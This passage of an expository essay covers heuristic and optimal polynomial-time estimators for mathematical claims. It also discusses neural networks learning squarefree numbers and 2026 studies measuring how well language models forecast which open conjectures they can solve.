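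They also estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need. When the probability was near 1 in 570,000, that many samples would usually include no such output, but the method's typical error was under 30% of the true value. The method beat the alternatives they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

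These networks were untrained, however, and the center wants to understand trained ones. As a step toward this, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with samples. They suspect that the estimates got worse as training gave the weights a structure that the method does not account for.

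One suggestion is to treat trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but somebody would first have to describe the structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do this by watching a network throughout training and recording each structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe such structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

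## Can the skill be learned from solved examples under a fixed computing budget?

A heuristic estimator needs somebody to supply the arguments. But a person who had never heard of the prime number theorem could still reach a credence of about 7% for Gowers's number by testing a few thousand other numbers near one million and counting the primes. The same results would show that the primes always ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Perhaps judging any unproved claim is the same kind of prediction, in which we learn from settled questions which features go with truth, then look for them in unsettled ones.

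Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, thought in 1884 that mathematics was poorly suited to induction because it lacks the uniformity of other fields. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) interprets him as worrying that mathematical propositions are not samples from one population. Two balls from an urn may differ only by chance, whereas 1,006,439 is composite and 1,006,441 is prime because of the differences between the numbers themselves.

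MacFie replies briefly that the analogy with other kinds of uncertainty may hold again for a reasoner with limited resources. These two numbers show how. Someone who has tried dividing only by 2, 3 and 5 has found nothing that separates them, so for him both belong to a population in which 27% of the numbers are prime. He could split that population by trying 7, but until he does, induction works on it as well as it does on draws from an urn. This is a good answer for primes, but it doesn't solve the old problem of which claims to count as alike when the claim is a famous conjecture.

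### Scoring methods instead of single credences

MacFie evaluates methods, meaning programs that take any question from some class and return a number from 0 to 1. If the class contains only one question, the best program returns the right answer, 0 or 1. That program exists even if nobody knows which answer is right, so a credence such as 90% can never be the best output for a class of one question.

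Scoring a method by its worst result doesn't help either. Answering 0.5 to everything guarantees a squared error of 0.25, and any method that ever puts more than 0.5 on the wrong answer does worse on that question. MacFie therefore averages the score over many questions, weighted by how often each is likely to come up, and looks for the best method within a fixed limit on computation. This partly meets Savage's request for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, but someone still has to choose the limit.

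The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted in 1993 that a paper from about 2100 might show that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. MacFie doubts that such a number could be fully objective, because it would depend on which class of questions one put the conjecture in.

### The best estimate within a time limit

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) makes this idea precise. Its introductory example is a car with the number plate 7614829. A friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite, so a bet on prime is worthwhile if the probability that it is prime is above 1/11, or about 9%. About 6.3% of numbers near this one are prime, and finding that a small prime p does not divide it multiplies the credence that it is prime by p/(p − 1).

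| Divisors excluded | Credence that the number is prime | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 0.059 |
| 2 | 12.6% | 0.055 |
| 2 and 3 | 18.9% | 0.051 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 23.7% | 0.048 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 27.6% | 0.046 |
| All primes below 100 | 52% | 0.030 |

The last column is an average over all numbers of about this size, as in the earlier example of numbers near one million. No other way of using the same checks has a lower average. Kosoy stops after 5, rounds the density to 6% and accepts the bet at about 22%. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses, but it was still a good bet.

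In the general definition, questions come in sizes k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for each size there is a probability distribution over the questions. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator is a program that reads a question and outputs a number, taking a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of k. An estimator P is optimal if, for every other such estimator Q,

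average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k)

where ε(k) eventually becomes smaller than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power. In other words, no fast program has a noticeably lower squared error.

A fast program can test exactly whether a number is prime, so the optimal estimates under this definition are close to 0 or 1, and primality isn't a true example. As Kosoy notes, the story about the number plate needs a tighter time limit. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, give a better example. Cryptography relies on them, though nobody has proved that any exist. Suppose someone picks two random strings of 0s and 1s, u and v, and publishes v and g(u), where g is a one-way function that never gives two strings the same result. The question is whether the number of places where u and v both have a 1 is odd. The published strings determine the answer,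 but no fast program can guess it noticeably better than a coin toss, so the optimal estimator always answers 1/2.

Optimal estimators are well calibrated wherever they give similar estimates to a large enough share of the questions. Suppose one of them gave 70% to a tenth of all questions and only 60% of those were true. A slightly longer program could copy it but give 60% on those questions. This would lower the squared error by 0.01 on that tenth, and so by 0.001 overall, which contradicts the assumption that the first program was optimal. Kosoy also proves counterparts of other laws of probability. For instance, if two questions can't both have the answer yes, adding their optimal estimates gives an optimal estimate for whether either does.

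### When such an estimator exists

Two optimal estimators for the same problem must nearly agree. If P₁ and P₂ are both optimal, consider a third program that outputs the midpoint between them. Its squared error is

½ × (error of P₁) + ½ × (error of P₂) − ¼ × average of (P₁ − P₂)²

If two optimal estimators differed noticeably on average, the midpoint of their estimates would be more accurate than at least one of them, which is impossible because both are optimal. The distribution of questions and the time limit therefore determine the credences on average, which the loosened probability rules of Garber and Gaifman could not do. Two optimal estimators can still disagree completely about a few questions.

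Some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose that all questions of the same size have the same answer and that no fast program can work it out. For each size, either the program that always outputs 0 or the program that always outputs 1 is right. An optimal estimator would have to do nearly as well as both, so it would have to be right almost every time, which contradicts the assumption that no fast program can work out the answer.

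Kosoy avoids this problem by giving the estimator advice, a short string for each size and time limit, which the estimator doesn't have to calculate. Some string always describes the best short program, so with advice every problem has an optimal estimator. "Optimal" here has a slightly weaker sense, in which ε can be large for some time limits if it is small for most. But there may be no way to find the right string.

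The more useful theorem applies when a fast program can produce random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. The estimator can then learn from solved examples. Given a limit of K steps per run, it collects (log₂ K)⁴ examples, tries every program of up to log₂ K bits on all of them, picks the program with the lowest total squared error and runs it on the new question. Kosoy proves that this method is optimal in the same weaker sense.

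The method is as impractical as the logical induction algorithm. With a limit of about a million steps per run, it would run about two million programs on 160,000 examples each, which could take 3.5 × 10^17 steps. Even then, it would only consider programs of at most 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text take up.

Good examples also don't guarantee a useful estimate. In the one-way function problem, anyone can choose u and v first, work out the answer and then calculate g(u). This produces unlimited solved questions of the right kind, but the best estimate after studying them is still 1/2.

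### What networks learn about whole numbers

Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, trained small neural networks to predict whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. They trained on 1.8 million numbers up to 10 trillion and were tested on 200,000 new ones. The networks received only each number's remainders after division by the first 100 primes. These remainders don't directly show whether a square divides the number. For example, the remainder after dividing by 2 shows whether a number is even but not whether 4 divides it.

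About 60.8% of whole numbers are squarefree, so always guessing "squarefree" is right that often. The best networks were right 70.6% of the time. Lowry-Duda then trained a network on only the remainders after division by 2 and 3, and it was still right 70.1% of the time. This is because about 81% of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41% of even ones, so guessing "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70.3% of the time. The networks had learned roughly what the person with the number plate knew, that small divisors help predict whether a number is squarefree.

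The networks did no better than guessing on a related question, whether a squarefree number has an even or odd number of prime factors, which decides the pluses and minuses in the Mertens total. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, proves that a standard way of training simple networks must fail here when the inputs are the number's remainders or its digits in a fixed prime base. As the inputs get longer, the probability of learning anything noticeable about the signs shrinks towards zero, unless the amount of training grows faster than any fixed power of the input length. The theorem doesn't cover the more flexible networks behind language models, but Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too.

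### Forecasts for 87 open problems

Language models can give credences on almost any question, so researchers can test them directly on open conjectures. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes with the tools of calculus. The model had to choose conjectures for which it put its chance of finding a proof or disproof at 50% or more, and to state that chance for each. Copies of the model then worked on them until 1 September 2026.

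The researchers excluded eight problems that turned out to be solved already and five that were badly stated. The model solved nine of the remaining 87. Lean checked the proofs, though some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library lacks.

| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
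| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The stated chances averaged 62%, so a well-calibrated forecaster would have solved about 54 problems. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. But the ranking had some value. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

Replacing each stated chance with the share of problems solved in its row of the table would keep the ranking and lower the Brier score to 0.083. That score overstates the model's skill, because the correction uses the results themselves. Giving all 87 problems the overall rate of 10% would already score 0.093, so the ranking adds little. The evidence for the ranking is also thin, since five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related problems. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that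 more effort may have gone into some problems than others, which could also have affected the ranking.

The model's typical mistake was to reduce a problem to a smaller one and treat it as nearly solved. For example, it gave itself an 85% chance on a conjecture about a surface called a catenoid, and reduced the conjecture to the signs of two quantities, which it could not establish. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) attributes such overconfidence to language models having learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do.

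These forecasts gave the chance that a conjecture would be either proved or disproved, so a forecast of 85% doesn't show whether the model thought the conjecture was true. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a trained system's credences in the truth of open conjectures. Work on predicting what is provable comes closer. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes training a theorem prover to pick which of several proposed answers to a problem it can prove. But picking answers is a yes-or-no judgement, so it doesn't test calibration.

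### How solved problems differ from unsolved ones

Kosoy's learning theorem requires the solved examples to come from the same distribution as the questions one wants to judge. This is easy to arrange with primes but harder with conjectures, because the conjectures one wants to judge are those that nobody has managed to solve.

A study of newer and mostly obscure conjectures suggests how much this could matter. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen recent papers and gave them to three OpenAI models in turn, with each later model trying only the conjectures still unresolved.

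| Attempt | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Share of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49 | 33 | 60% |
| Second | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| Third | 6 | 11 | 35% |

Someone who learned only from the first attempt would expect 60% of conjectures to be false, but only 35% of those resolved on the third attempt were false. We would expect this if false conjectures are often easier to settle. But the third attempt produced only 17 results, and it used a stronger model, which may be better at finding proofs. Only language models checked the answers, and about 84% of the answers passed.

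The other 75 conjectures remained unresolved, so the false share of the whole sample could be anywhere from 35%, if all 75 are true, to 72.5%, if all 75 are false. We can't use the 125 proposed answers to narrow that range without assuming something about how the two groups are related.

Statisticians can often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases it lacks. If young conjectures get solved more often than old ones, they can count each solved old conjecture several times. This works when visible features account for which cases are missing, but not when the answer itself also affects which are missing. The visible features also seem to explain little about which conjectures get solved. A language model had scored the conjectures in advance for how likely they were to be solved soon. The average score was 0.34 for those later proved and 0.26 for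 those left unresolved, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

The answers can be misleading too. Many of the early counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected seemed to exploit a condition that the mathematicians who posed the conjecture had left out. One conjecture in number theory failed for the trivial group, which has only one element and which they may never have meant to include. A system trained on such cases would partly learn which mathematicians state their conjectures carefully.

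A better test would train a system on claims settled before some date and score its credences on claims settled later. The 2026 results would make this test much harder than before, because they include claims that had gone unsolved for decades. But the system must not have read the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which contains 68 conjectures with no known proof as of August 2026, suggests leaving out any that somebody resolves before a model's training data ends. Even then, the test could only score credences on claims that somebody had managed to settle. Success would show that the skill carries over from easier problems to harder ones, which is some reason to trust it on still harder problems.

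### Does good judgement explain itself?

Suppose a trained system passed such a test and gave Goldbach's conjecture a 99.9% probability of being true. Mathematicians could use that number as they use the opinion of a colleague with a good record. But they would not learn from it what would have to go wrong for the conjecture to be false, which they can learn from the random model of the primes.

Lowry-Duda reports a similar point from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. A network that is given the numbers themselves, instead of their remainders, slowly learns to check whether they are divisible by 4, 9, 25 and other small squares. With enough training, it would probably predict almost perfectly which numbers are squarefree, but people would learn almost nothing new from it.

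The definition of an optimal estimator explains why 24% was a reasonable credence for the number plate. Nobody limited to dividing by 2, 3 and 5 could have done better on average. This holds however the estimator works, even if it is a program found by blind search. The definition doesn't explain why primes are as common as they are, which requires the prime number theorem.

In the squarefree experiment, the network's results drew attention to a pattern, and a person explained it. Lowry-Duda tried several variations of the experiment before testing the remainders for 2 and 3 alone, and then derived the 81% and 41% mathematically. Such an explanation also helps with the gap between solved and unsolved problems. The networks were given no number above 10 trillion, so their scores alone give no assurance about larger ones. The derivation covers larger numbers too, because it shows that up to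 any large limit, squarefree numbers are about twice as likely to be odd as even.
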